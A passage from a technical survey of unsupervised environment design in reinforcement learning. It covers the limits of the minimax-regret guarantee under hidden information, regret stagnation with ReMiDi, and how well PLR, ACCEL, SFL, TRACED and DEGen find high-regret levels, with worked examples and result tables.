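|---|---|---|
| PLR, 2021 mazes | 0.5, 0.95 | 0.5 |
| PLR, JaxNav | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| PLR, Minigrid | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| PLR, XLand-Minigrid | 0.5, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SFL, JaxNav | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 |
| SFL, Minigrid | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 |
| SFL, XLand-Minigrid | 0.75, 1 | 1 |

The PLR rows are weak evidence that random levels are good training data. In original PLR, a lower share of replays also means a faster search for new levels, which may be why a share of 0.5 did best. The SFL rows don't have this problem, and in two of the three environments, leaving out random levels worked best. The rule in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* therefore fits Minigrid but not the other two environments. But SFL doesn't look for the levels with the highest regret, so its results bear on the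 practical advice from 2021 and not on the theorem.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because experimenters match the methods differently. In mazes, robust PLR's significant advantage in 2021 was over original PLR with the same number of updates, while Coward and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps. At equal steps, the 2021 lead of about 0.1 has a standard error of roughly 0.14, and the JaxUED difference with 25 walls is −0.01 with a standard error of about 0.05. These results are compatible, and they suggest that robust PLR does better than original PLR in mazes when it gets twice as many steps, and about as well when both get the same number.

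Matching can't explain the car-racing result, where robust PLR won clearly with half the updates. It also can't explain why domain randomization scored 0.69 in JaxUED but only 0.55 in *minimax*, because domain randomization learns from every step under either rule. Coward and colleagues changed domain randomization so that episodes unfinished at the end of a batch continue in the next one, whereas code written for replay methods starts a new set of levels and loses the rest of the episode. The older comparisons may therefore have underrated domain randomization. Settings also matter. In *minimax*, Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that a larger batch of parallel environments alone could greatly improve success on the test mazes.

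The similarity between the random levels and the test levels should also matter. Training on random levels prepares a student well for similar test levels, and the game implies that original PLR will do at least as well as robust PLR there. Craftax is the extreme case, since its test levels come from the same distribution as its random training levels. A student there has less to gain from curation, and doing worse on the test doesn't show that a method has failed to lower worst-case regret.

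The JaxUED mazes don't fit this explanation well, though. Random mazes with up to 60 walls should be closer to the test mazes than those with up to 25, yet domain randomization led only in the 25-wall setting. Raising the limit to 60 walls improved domain randomization by 0.15, robust PLR by 0.20 and original PLR by 0.25, while the two PLR variants never differed by more than 0.06. The range of levels the generator could produce therefore mattered far more than whether the student learned from them before replay. Jiang and colleagues had warned in 2021 that replay methods depend completely on the quality of the levels the generator proposes.

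Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer separate the methods. The 50-block mazes were an early case. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* left out single-robot JaxNav because results there were "highly saturated". The paper also cites Kinetix, a 2025 benchmark of physics-based tasks, as evidence that domain randomization falls behind in more complex environments. Training only on curated levels might matter more in such environments. But saturation doesn't explain why the two variants tied in JaxUED's 25-wall mazes, because their success rates were only 0.46 and 0.47.

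Robust PLR may also gain little because its curator chooses the wrong levels. The game assumes that every replayed level is one of the student's worst, but Rutherford and colleagues found that in JaxNav the buffer held mostly levels the student could already solve. When this happens, blocking updates on random levels may remove some of the levels the student could still learn from.

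## 2022 to 2024: cases where the minimax-regret policy is not the one wanted

If the curator always finds the levels of highest regret and training reaches an exact equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is R*, the smallest possible value. A designer may still prefer a different policy. Jiang and Dennis co-wrote two papers, in 2022 and 2024, on environments where this happens. In both papers, the student cannot observe certain facts, such as whether a road is icy or which arm of a maze holds the goal.

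### Wrong odds for hidden facts

A curriculum changes how often the student meets each kind of level. This does no harm if the student can tell which level it is on, because it can learn the right behavior for each. If part of the level stays hidden, the student has to act on how likely each possibility is, and it learns those probabilities from its training levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the resulting mismatch between training and deployment curriculum-induced covariate shift. In their example, a self-driving car will rarely meet black ice where it is deployed, but a teacher that looks for difficult roads may show it ice often, and the car then learns to drive slowly in fair weather.

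In a simple example, each level has a hidden coin that has already landed. In the real world, the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The student can call heads, call tails or pass. A correct call gives a reward of 1, a wrong call gives 0 and a pass gives 0.6.

| | Return on heads | Return on tails | Average at 50:50 | Average at 80:20 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
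| Call tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pass | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A teacher that shows heads and tails equally often is in equilibrium with a student that always passes. At even odds, neither call beats passing, and the student's regret is 0.4 on both levels, so the teacher gains nothing by changing the odds. R* is therefore 0.4, and the guarantee holds exactly. But at the true odds, passing earns 0.6, while calling heads would earn 0.8.

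Partial evidence doesn't fix this problem. Suppose the student gets a clue that is right 70% of the time, and the clue points to tails. At the true odds, the chance of heads is still 0.24/0.38, or 63%, so the student should call heads. A student trained at even odds puts that chance at 30% and calls tails. The training odds are irrelevant only if the clue is always right and both kinds of level appear in training.

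Whether passing is a mistake depends on how much the designer trusts the 80% figure. Minimax regret is a rule for people who don't know the odds, and passing is reasonable for them. Jiang and colleagues consider a designer who does know the odds, for example from weather records or the rules of a game of chance.

### SAMPLR: real situations, corrected outcomes

The simplest correction stops the teacher from choosing the hidden facts. The teacher still chooses the visible parts of each level, but the coin always follows its true odds. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works well when the hidden fact affects only the final reward, as the coin does, but ice changes what happens all along the road. If icy stretches appear only as often as in reality, the student gets little practice on them.

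Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) lets the curator choose icy roads anyway and corrects what the student learns from them. On fresh levels it works like robust PLR. A replay goes as follows:

1. The curator picks a level from the buffer, including its hidden facts, and the student starts to play it.
2. At each step, a belief model computes how likely each setting of the hidden facts is, given the true odds and everything that has happened so far.
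3. The algorithm draws one setting from those probabilities and copies the current state into a second simulator with that setting.
4. The second simulator carries out the student's action. Its reward and next state replace the real ones in the update and in the level's score.
5. The first simulator continues with the level that the curator chose, so the student still gets into rare situations.

In the coin example, calling heads still earns the reward 80% of the time, even if half of the replayed levels are tails. In the paper's car-racing environment, the odds of ice also depend on what the student has already met. Each track has its own rate of ice, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which averages 6%. If five of the first ten tiles are icy, the distribution becomes Beta(6, 20), which averages 23%, so the student learns to expect more ice after meeting some.

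Jiang and colleagues prove that if a student trained with this method is within ε of the best decisions on the levels where it falls furthest short, it is within ε on every level, including levels that are rare at the true odds. The proof compares the student with the best policy given the true odds, whereas ordinary regret compares it with a policy that may be right about the hidden fact by luck. A student that always calls heads has a shortfall of 0 by the proof's measure but a regret of 1 on tails levels. So SAMPLR doesn't preserve the minimax-regret guarantee as defined here, although Jiang and colleagues say it does. In the coin example, it raises worst-case regret from 0.4 to 1.0 in exchange for a higher average.

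### Fruit and black ice

The first experiment was a more elaborate version of the coin example. The student had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking down the locked doors between them, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct on 70% of levels, for a reward of 3, and the banana was correct on the rest, for a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana gives an average return of 3.0, and always choosing the apple gives 2.1. After 200 million steps, domain randomization had leveled off at a return of about 1.0 because its students struggled to get through the rooms. Robust PLR did worst. With naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR here, robust PLR's students reached the fruit in more complex levels and learned to choose the banana.

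The equilibrium alone can't explain robust PLR's failure. The minimax-regret student chooses the banana 10 times in 13, which makes its regret equal on both kinds of level. At the true odds, it would earn an average reward of 2.79, only 7% below the best possible. But the curriculum kept shifting between levels where the apple was correct and levels where the banana was, and the student kept adapting to the latest odds.

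In the second experiment, cars drove on Formula One tracks with invisible ice, on which they could neither accelerate nor brake. The table gives the average return over ten training runs of 5 million steps each.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
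| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding at the true odds of ice and did better on icier tracks, significantly so at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. Practice on deliberately chosen ice therefore helped without making the cars too cautious. Robust PLR had the opposite problem to the one in the self-driving example. Its students encountered less ice than those trained with domain randomization, probably because dry tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret.

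These results show how well the correction works with perfect information, since the second simulator was an exact copy of the first and the belief model used the exact distribution of ice. In other settings, a designer would have to learn both from data, and errors in either would reintroduce incorrect probabilities. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* also assumes that the simulator can return to any exact state and that the curriculum includes every level that can occur in deployment.

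A designer who has examples of the target levels but doesn't know their probabilities might use *DRED* (2024) instead. It generates new training levels from a small sample of target levels, which limits how far the curriculum can drift from them.

### Two mazes that stop the learning

The second problem remains even if the designer has no particular odds in mind. Beukman and colleagues describe an environment with two kinds of level, T-mazes and ordinary mazes. In a T-maze, the student must turn left or right, and receives a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The correct turn is left in half of the T-mazes and right in the other half, but they all look alike to the student. In an ordinary maze, the student receives a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

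No student can avoid regret on the T-mazes. If it turns left with probability a, its regret is 2(1 − a) where left is correct and 2a where right is correct. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. The student minimizes its worst-case regret by turning each way with probability 1/2, which leaves an irreducible regret of 1.0 on both. In an ordinary maze, regret is at most 0.9, and a student can remove it completely by learning to solve the maze.

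| Policy | Left T-maze | Right T-maze | Ordinary mazes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes, never moves in ordinary mazes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Guesses in T-mazes, solves ordinary mazes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always turns left, solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The first two policies are both minimax-regret policies. The criterion depends only on a policy's maximum regret, and regret in the ordinary mazes never exceeds 1.0. A policy can therefore do anything in those mazes, from solving all of them to never moving, without affecting whether it meets the criterion.

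A regret-maximizing teacher makes this worse because it shows the student only T-mazes, half of each kind. Each T-maze gives a regret of 1.0, while any other level gives at most 0.9. The student can't improve on the T-mazes and never trains on the mazes where it could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. More training doesn't help because this is already an exact equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

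### How much return the guarantee can miss

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formula that covers both problems. Let Λ_D be the distribution of levels the student will face after training, and define the irreducible regret gap as

g = R* − minπ′ Regret(π′, Λ_D).

A minimax-regret policy then has an average return on Λ_D within g of the best possible, because its regret there is at most R*, even the best policy for Λ_D has regret equal to the second term, and the return lost is at most the difference. If the policy's worst-case regret is ε above R*, the bound becomes g + ε.

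In the coin example, always calling heads gives an average regret of 0.2 at the true odds, so g is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is exactly how much the student loses by passing. If the T-maze student then faces only ordinary mazes, g is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. The return on those mazes is never more than 0.9, so a student with zero return would still satisfy the bound.

### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

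Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax-regret policy where it matters and improve it elsewhere. Their rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works in rounds:

1. Solve the ordinary game between the student and a regret-maximizing teacher. Call every level that the teacher shows with a positive probability settled.
2. Fix the student's behavior on every history that can arise when it plays a settled level. A history is everything the student has observed and done so far.
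3. Solve the game again. The teacher can now choose only from the other levels, and the student can change its behavior only on histories that step 2 has not fixed.
4. Add the new teacher's levels to the settled ones and return to step 2, until no levels remain.

In the example, the first round fixes the student's guess in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different from the start, so the student can still learn in them. The second teacher can choose only ordinary mazes, and it shows those the student has not yet solved.

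The refinement theorem guarantees that after every round, the student's policy is still a minimax-regret policy for the whole level space, its regret on settled levels is unchanged, and its largest regret on the levels that were unsettled before the round is no higher.

Playing a settled level produces only fixed histories, so the student's return there doesn't change. On the other levels, the student could always keep its old policy, so solving the new game can't raise its largest regret there. Worst-case regret over all levels therefore stays at R*, the minimum. Each round settles at least one more level, so the process ends if the level space is finite.

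The theorem guarantees no increase, which is weaker than guaranteeing the best possible result on the remaining levels. If an unsettled level begins exactly like a settled one, the student must start it the same way, even if another first move would be better.

The refinement does not help in the coin example. The first teacher shows both heads and tails, so the first round fixes the policy on every level, and that policy is to pass. Choosing between 0.6 and 0.8 at the true odds requires information about those odds, and no refinement of worst-case regret includes it.

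### Why settled behavior has to stay fixed

Beukman and colleagues use a bet to show that requiring a minimax-regret decision at every history can destroy the original guarantee. The student is in one of two levels, A or B. It sees a clue that is right 99% of the time, and must then bet 100 dollars on which level it is in. Following the clue returns 98 dollars on average, 2 dollars less than always being right, so its worst-case regret is 2.

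Suppose the student sees the clue for A and applies the rule again. Both levels are still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of 200 dollars in either one. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the student flips a fair coin to keep its regret at 100. A student that does this after every clue has a worst-case regret of 100 dollars from the start, instead of 2.

The same problem concerns economists who use minimax regret to choose statistical procedures. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that someone who starts by allowing every possible belief, and updates each one on data that every state could have produced, still allows every possible belief afterward and so has learned nothing. The original minimax rule does respond to data, because at equilibrium it is the best response to one particular belief, which in UED is the teacher's distribution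 over levels. But after seeing the data, the person may find that belief unreasonable and may want to abandon the rule.

It is also unclear which plans to compare the student with once it has acted. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) points out that regret depends on the menu of options, and that some plans are no longer available after the first move. Counting those plans can make the rule impossible to satisfy. For example, suppose two levels look alike at first but require different first moves, and the next observation reveals which level it is. No policy can have made the right first move for both. Excluding the unavailable plans leads to the problem with the bet. Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret avoids both difficulties by never revising the policy at a history that can occur on a settled level.

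### ReMiDi in practice

The algorithm that applies this rule is called Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi). In theory it trains a new policy in each round and combines them. The version that Beukman and colleagues tested keeps one neural network and several buffers:

1. Run robust PLR for 1,000 iterations with the first buffer.
2. Close that buffer and open a second one. For each candidate level, carry out the student's actions on the stored levels as well and compare the observations. Reject the candidate if it looks the same as a stored level throughout.
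3. Train on the new buffer, but update the student only on the parts of an episode that it can distinguish from earlier levels.
4. Open another buffer after every 1,000 iterations, up to a fixed number, and stay with the last one. In the mazes there were four buffers of 256 levels each.

The experiments compared ReMiDi with robust PLR using the true regret instead of the usual scores, except in the robotics tasks, where the best return came from a trained agent. Any failure therefore could not be due to the curator's estimation errors.

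The smallest test had six levels in three pairs. The student chose between two actions, and the two levels in each pair looked the same but had opposite correct answers. In one pair, the student won or lost 1.0, so guessing gave an irreducible regret of 1.0. In each of the other pairs, the stakes were 0.1 on one level and 0.7 on the other. Choosing the correct action for the 0.7 level seven times in eight limits regret to 0.175 on both levels, but the minimax-regret guarantee would allow anything up to 1.0. The ordinary regret-maximizing teacher soon stopped showing these two pairs, and its student never reached the lowest possible regret on them, while ReMiDi's student did.

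The lever game is the clearest example. The student pulls one of 64 levers, and either sees which one is correct or has to guess. When the answer is visible, the correct lever earns 1 and a wrong one −1. When it is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. ReMiDi and robust PLR both satisfied minimax regret, and their students found a hidden answer about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's student always pulled the correct lever, but robust PLR's student was close to random because it had almost never trained on such levels.

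In the robotics tasks, a simulated robot had to walk in one kind of level and guess an unobservable action in the other, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives average walking returns over ten runs. The return-minimizing method is robust PLR with low return as its score.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Return-minimizing teacher | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
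| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The maze experiments used the T-mazes and, separately, levels on which the teacher blindfolded the student. In both, robust PLR trained almost entirely on the levels with irreducible regret, and ReMiDi solved more of the test mazes. The blindfolded students still learned to solve many mazes, which is better than one might expect. Each T-maze had a different random boundary that did not affect the task. Without these boundaries, there would have been only two distinct T-mazes, leaving most of the buffer free for other levels.

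ReMiDi has practical limits. It must check whether an earlier level could have produced the current history, which is easy in these deterministic environments. In environments with chance events, it would need a learned belief model. A few rounds also won't fix the policy's behavior on every level when the level space is large. And because all rounds share one network, later training can change behavior that the theorem requires to stay fixed.

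### When plain minimax regret is enough

The guarantee of plain minimax regret still holds in all of these examples. The T-maze student's regret never exceeds 1.0, and no policy could guarantee less. Every Bayesian level-perfect policy is also a minimax-regret policy, so the refinement keeps the original aim and adds to it.

The problem also disappears if one policy can be optimal on every level, because R* is then zero and any minimax-regret policy must be optimal on each level. Beukman and colleagues confirmed this by giving each of the same six small levels a distinct observation. The ordinary teacher's student then reached zero regret on all of them. For environments where the agent sees the whole level, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a stronger result: a policy is within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels if and only if its worst-case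 regret is within ε of the minimum. Anyone who wants that kind of robustness must therefore choose among the minimax-regret policies. For partially observable environments, the paper recommends a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

Most benchmarks are closer to this favorable case. Beukman and colleagues designed their environments to have high irreducible regret, and acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier ones. They attribute this to two things: one policy can often do well on all levels, and practical scores measure regret imperfectly. The second reason doesn't apply to their own T-mazes. If a student guesses in a T-maze and correctly predicts an average return of 0, the level's MaxMC score is 1.0 once the student has guessed right on it, and its average PVL is 0.5. With no discounting, an ordinary maze whose average return the student predicts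 correctly can't score above 0.9 on MaxMC or 0.225 on PVL, so either score would keep the T-mazes at the top of the buffer.

Later work has mostly added criteria besides regret for choosing levels. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds a measure of each level's novelty, so that high regret alone doesn't decide the curriculum. The variety term in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, which Beukman co-wrote, has a similar effect. Beukman and colleagues had argued in 2024 that this would help but not solve the underlying problem, because a teacher that still prioritizes high-regret levels will keep training the student on levels where it can't improve.

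The 2025 framework also offers learnability as an alternative to regret. Learnability favors levels with variable results, so on a pass-or-fail scale it is highest for a T-maze that the student gets right half the time, even though there is nothing left to learn.

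## 2022 to 2026: whether the curator finds the levels of highest regret

The minimax-regret guarantee assumes that the curator shows the student the levels where its regret is highest in the whole level space. A real curator can replay only the levels in its buffer, spreads its replays over many of them, and ranks them by an estimate of regret. These three limits add to δ, the gap between the student's worst-case regret and its average regret in training.

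Let b be the highest true regret of any level in the buffer, and r the average regret on the levels that the curator replays. Let m be what that average would be if the curator used the same replay formula but ranked the buffer correctly. Robust PLR trains only on replayed levels, so

δ = [ W(π) − b ] + [ b − m ] + [ m − r ].

The bracketed terms are the errors of reach, smoothing and measurement. None can be negative, because a correct ranking gives the largest weights to the levels with the highest regret. Each error loosens the bound on worst-case regret by its own size.

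### Reach: levels that never enter the buffer

Suppose one kind of level makes up one in a million random draws. The chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 draws is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The chance that such a level appears at least once is 39% in a 2021 maze run with roughly 490,000 fresh levels, and 2% in a car-racing run with 20,000 fresh tracks. Even if it appears, it may not enter the buffer, because a level that the student fails may score too low.

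ACCEL, the 2022 variant of robust PLR, draws random levels and also makes small edits to replayed ones, such as adding or removing walls. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes this editing as exploring the neighborhood of high-regret levels. Jiang traces the idea to POET, an earlier method that evolves levels together with a population of specialist agents. ACCEL instead trains a single generalist.

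A simplified calculation shows how much editing can shorten the search. Suppose a level needs six features, and a random draw gets each one right one time in ten, so one random level in a million has all six. Suppose each edit redraws one feature of the best level so far. Starting with none of the features, the search takes 10 + 12 + 15 + 20 + 30 + 60 = 147 edits on average. But this works only if each added feature raises the level's score. If five features are worth nothing without the sixth, the scores can't guide the search.

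Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) compared ACCEL with robust PLR in *TRACED*. They used BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses terrain with pits, stumps and stairs. After 20,000 updates, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 34% of attempts on six test terrains, compared with 6% for robust PLR. ACCEL had used 347 million steps and robust PLR 329 million. In mazes, however, robust PLR was slightly ahead after the same number of updates, with 65% to ACCEL's 60%.

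Editing did not let ACCEL reach the whole level space. Cho and colleagues classed a terrain as challenging if it exceeded at least two of four difficulty thresholds. ACCEL's buffer started with easy terrain. After 20,000 updates, 91% of the terrain in the buffer was of moderate difficulty and none was challenging. If the student's worst levels were among the challenging ones, ACCEL could not have found them by any ranking of the levels in this buffer.

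### Reach: generators that learn

A learned generator could build rare levels on purpose if its training were stable. With 25-block training mazes, PAIRED's success rate on 12 test mazes was 24%. Mediratta and colleagues raised it to 45% with their reward for varied choices, and to 59% by also having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. Imitation alone lowered it to 18%. Robust PLR reached 64%, but the difference between 59% and 64% is well within the noise of five runs.

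*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduces DEGen, a method whose generator starts with an empty maze and fills in only the tiles that come into the student's view, just before the student's next move. The generator can then receive a reward for each part of the maze, whereas PAIRED's adversary receives one only after finishing the whole maze.

The paper tested DEGen on mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the student can ignore the key, but in the test mazes it needs the key to reach the goal. The table gives success rates on the same test mazes after training on mazes of two sizes. Every method used the same regret estimate.

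| Size of training mazes | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 by 17 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 21 by 21 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The larger mazes hurt both replay methods badly but did not hurt DEGen, as one would expect if useful levels become rarer among random draws. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR.

DEGen also differs from the 2021 game in that its generator can respond to the student's moves. It could, for example, put the goal in whichever of two corridors the student did not enter. A student that picks a corridor at random goes wrong half the time on a fixed level, but would always go wrong against this generator. The proof of the guarantee requires a distribution of levels that does not depend on what the student does, so the proof does not carry over to DEGen unchanged.

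*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* extends the search much further by having a language model write levels as programs. The model gets a description of an existing level and the agent's success rates, and writes a variation that can change the rules of the game as well as the map. In Craftax, the agents' average return was 17% higher than with the strongest earlier method, and they sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with the other methods never won. This is good evidence that a wider search helps, but not evidence for the minimax-regret guarantee, because the method does not select levels by regret and spends a fifth of its training on the unmodified game.

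### Smoothing: replays spread over easier levels

Even if the buffer contains the student's worst level, the curator also replays lower-ranked and stale ones. Staleness accounted for 30% of the replay weighting in the 2021 maze experiments and 70% in car racing.

Suppose the student's worst-case regret is 0.9 and the buffer holds four levels with regrets of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the four ranks get 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the score-based probability. If the staleness-based probability is the same for every level, the errors are as follows.

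| | Staleness 30% | Staleness 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Smoothing | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Measurement, if the ranking is backward | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Total δ with a correct ranking | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Total δ with a backward ranking | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Giving staleness more weight increases the error if the scores are right and reduces it if they are badly wrong. It also keeps scores up to date, a benefit this example leaves out. A high staleness coefficient may therefore be sensible when the designer doesn't trust the scores.

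The temperature also matters in large buffers. Rutherford and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for PLR in Minigrid, with a buffer that holds up to 8,000 levels. At that setting, the top 100 levels get 54% of the score-based probability. With staleness weighted at 30%, at least a fifth of all replays go to the lower half of the buffer, assuming those levels are at least as stale as the rest.

Spreading replays across levels does harm only if some of them have lower regret than others. At an equilibrium, the levels in the teacher's mixture all have the same regret, so spreading replays among them does no harm.

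### Measurement: what the scores track

Rutherford and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the scores. They took the best agent that PLR with MaxMC had produced in single-robot JaxNav, had it play random levels, and collected 2,500 of them, with equal numbers in each tenth of the success-rate range from 0 to 1. They then had the agent play these levels again and compared each level's average score with its success rate, s.

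They also compared the scores with learnability, s(1 − s), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to reinforce, and 1 − s is how much the agent could still improve. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with the success rate, s. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores were so scattered that many mastered levels ranked alongside half-learned ones. On a solvable level where only success counts, regret is 1 − s, so a score that rises with s tends to rank levels in reverse order of regret. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value predictions are the cause, because the robot senses only nearby distances and the direction of its goal, which makes it hard to predict how an episode will end.

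A slight correlation would be thin evidence by itself. The contents of the buffers, averaged over training and three runs, are more telling:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
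| SFL, all random levels it tried | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFL, levels it selected | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Agents already solved the levels in PLR's buffers about 85% of the time. If every level had a success rate of 85%, the average learnability would be 0.13, so the much lower figures mean that the buffers held mostly levels the agent almost always or almost never solved. Any level with a success rate between 10% and 90% has a learnability of at least 0.09. With an average of 0.02, at most about 22% of the levels can be in that range.

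The table also implies an upper bound on the average regret in the buffer. A level's regret, measured in success rate, is at most 1 − s, and it is zero if the level is impossible. The average regret in the MaxMC buffer was therefore at most 0.16. If the agent never solved some solvable level, a curator that replayed this buffer evenly would have had an error of at least 0.84. PLR favors high-scoring levels, but the levels with the 50 highest scores also had very low learnability.

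SFL, a method for finding half-learned levels, measures success rates directly. In JaxNav, it plays 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each after every 50 updates and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. In Minigrid, it tries 25,000 levels at a time. The search takes little time because thousands of levels run in parallel and the agent does not learn from them. In Minigrid, it took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second iteration. On a slow simulator, it could take too long.

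On the levels where each agent did worst, SFL had higher success rates than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in both single-robot JaxNav and Minigrid. Averages over all solvable random levels differed much less, and most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed Minigrid mazes.

### Whether regret or its estimate is at fault

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether SFL's success means that regret is the wrong thing to maximize. They built a version of SFL that ranks levels by 1 − s instead of s(1 − s) and draws only solvable levels, which makes its score close to the true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, this version matched SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones, which suggests that the problem there was the estimate of regret rather than regret itself. When the same version could also draw impossible levels, it performed poorly because it selected them.

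SFL also measures each level over many more steps than PLR, which scores a level from a single visit. Rutherford and colleagues separated the effect of the score from that of longer measurement by swapping scores between the methods. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability than with MaxMC, and SFL did worse with PVL than with learnability, so the choice of score matters even when the rest of the method stays the same.

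The case for regret is weaker outside JaxNav. Another test used a score that approximates regret but gives zero to levels the agent never solves. This score worked about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, where a score that favored levels the agent usually solves came closer to SFL. This is possibly because an agent in XLand-Minigrid has to discover the rules by trial and error, so some of its regret may be irreducible, as in the T-mazes of the previous section. Rutherford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

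### TRACED: adding prediction errors

Cho and colleagues kept ACCEL's search and changed its score. Their method, TRACED, trains an extra network to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The new estimate of regret is

PVL + α × average prediction error,

where α sets the weight of the second term. The argument for it is that the regret of a single action depends partly on what happens afterward, which PVL captures poorly if the agent misunderstands how the environment works. TRACED also favors levels with high "co-learnability", meaning that after the agent trains on them, the estimated regret of the levels it replays next tends to fall.

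After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents succeeded in 66% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. But robust PLR reached 65% after 20,000 updates, so TRACED's advantage over it was mainly speed. Cho and colleagues stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because the success rates of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after peaking in longer runs. On BipedalWalker, TRACED reached 36% after 10,000 updates, slightly more than ACCEL's 34% after 20,000.

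It is unclear whether the prediction error or co-learnability contributes more to TRACED's performance. The paper has two tables that remove one part at a time in the mazes, and both give the full method a success rate of 70%. In one table, the rate falls to 40% without the prediction error and 65% without co-learnability. In the other, it falls to 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability.

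The paper's theoretical argument for using the prediction error also has a gap. Cho and colleagues show that the regret PVL misses because of wrong predictions about the environment is at most a constant times the prediction error. They conclude that adding this maximum to PVL gives a tighter bound on the estimate's error, but the missing regret could be zero. Suppose a student plays a level perfectly and predicts its return exactly, but can't predict the movements of an irrelevant object. Regret and PVL are then both zero, so the extra term makes the estimate worse. Cho and colleagues do acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy when the environment is highly random.

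In multi-robot JaxNav, TRACED did better than robust PLR and about as well as SFL, without SFL's extra search. This test used three runs and about a fifth as much training as the original SFL experiment.

### Maximized negative advantage: learning from near misses

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a regret estimate, maximized negative advantage (MNA), that is meant to identify episodes that went worse than they could have. If a student reaches a position from which it earns 0.8 on average and then earns nothing, it has probably made a mistake. In a deterministic environment, it could reach that position again by repeating its steps, so the best possible return is at least 0.8.

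With γ and λ at 1 and a single reward R at the end of the episode, the score is

MNA = (1/T) Σₜ [ max( V(sₜ), V(sₜ₊₁), …, R ) − R ],

or zero if the student has never solved the level. The full version discounts rewards and averages over shorter and longer stretches of the episode.

PVL responds to unexpected success and MNA to unexpected failure. Suppose the student predicts returns of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 over four steps and then fails. The four terms of the MNA sum are 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so MNA is their average, 0.55, and PVL is 0. If the student makes the same predictions but succeeds and earns 0.9, MNA is 0 and PVL is 0.425.

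The two scores are more alike on average than this suggests. If every episode returns 1 or 0 and V always gives the correct chance of success, PVL is the average of V(1 − V) over the steps. MNA is at least as large, because the highest later prediction is never below the current one. If V stays at s throughout, both equal the learnability s(1 − s). MNA is larger when the student comes close to the goal and then fails.

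The next table gives success rates on hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight runs. In Sokoban, the student has to push boxes onto marked squares.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
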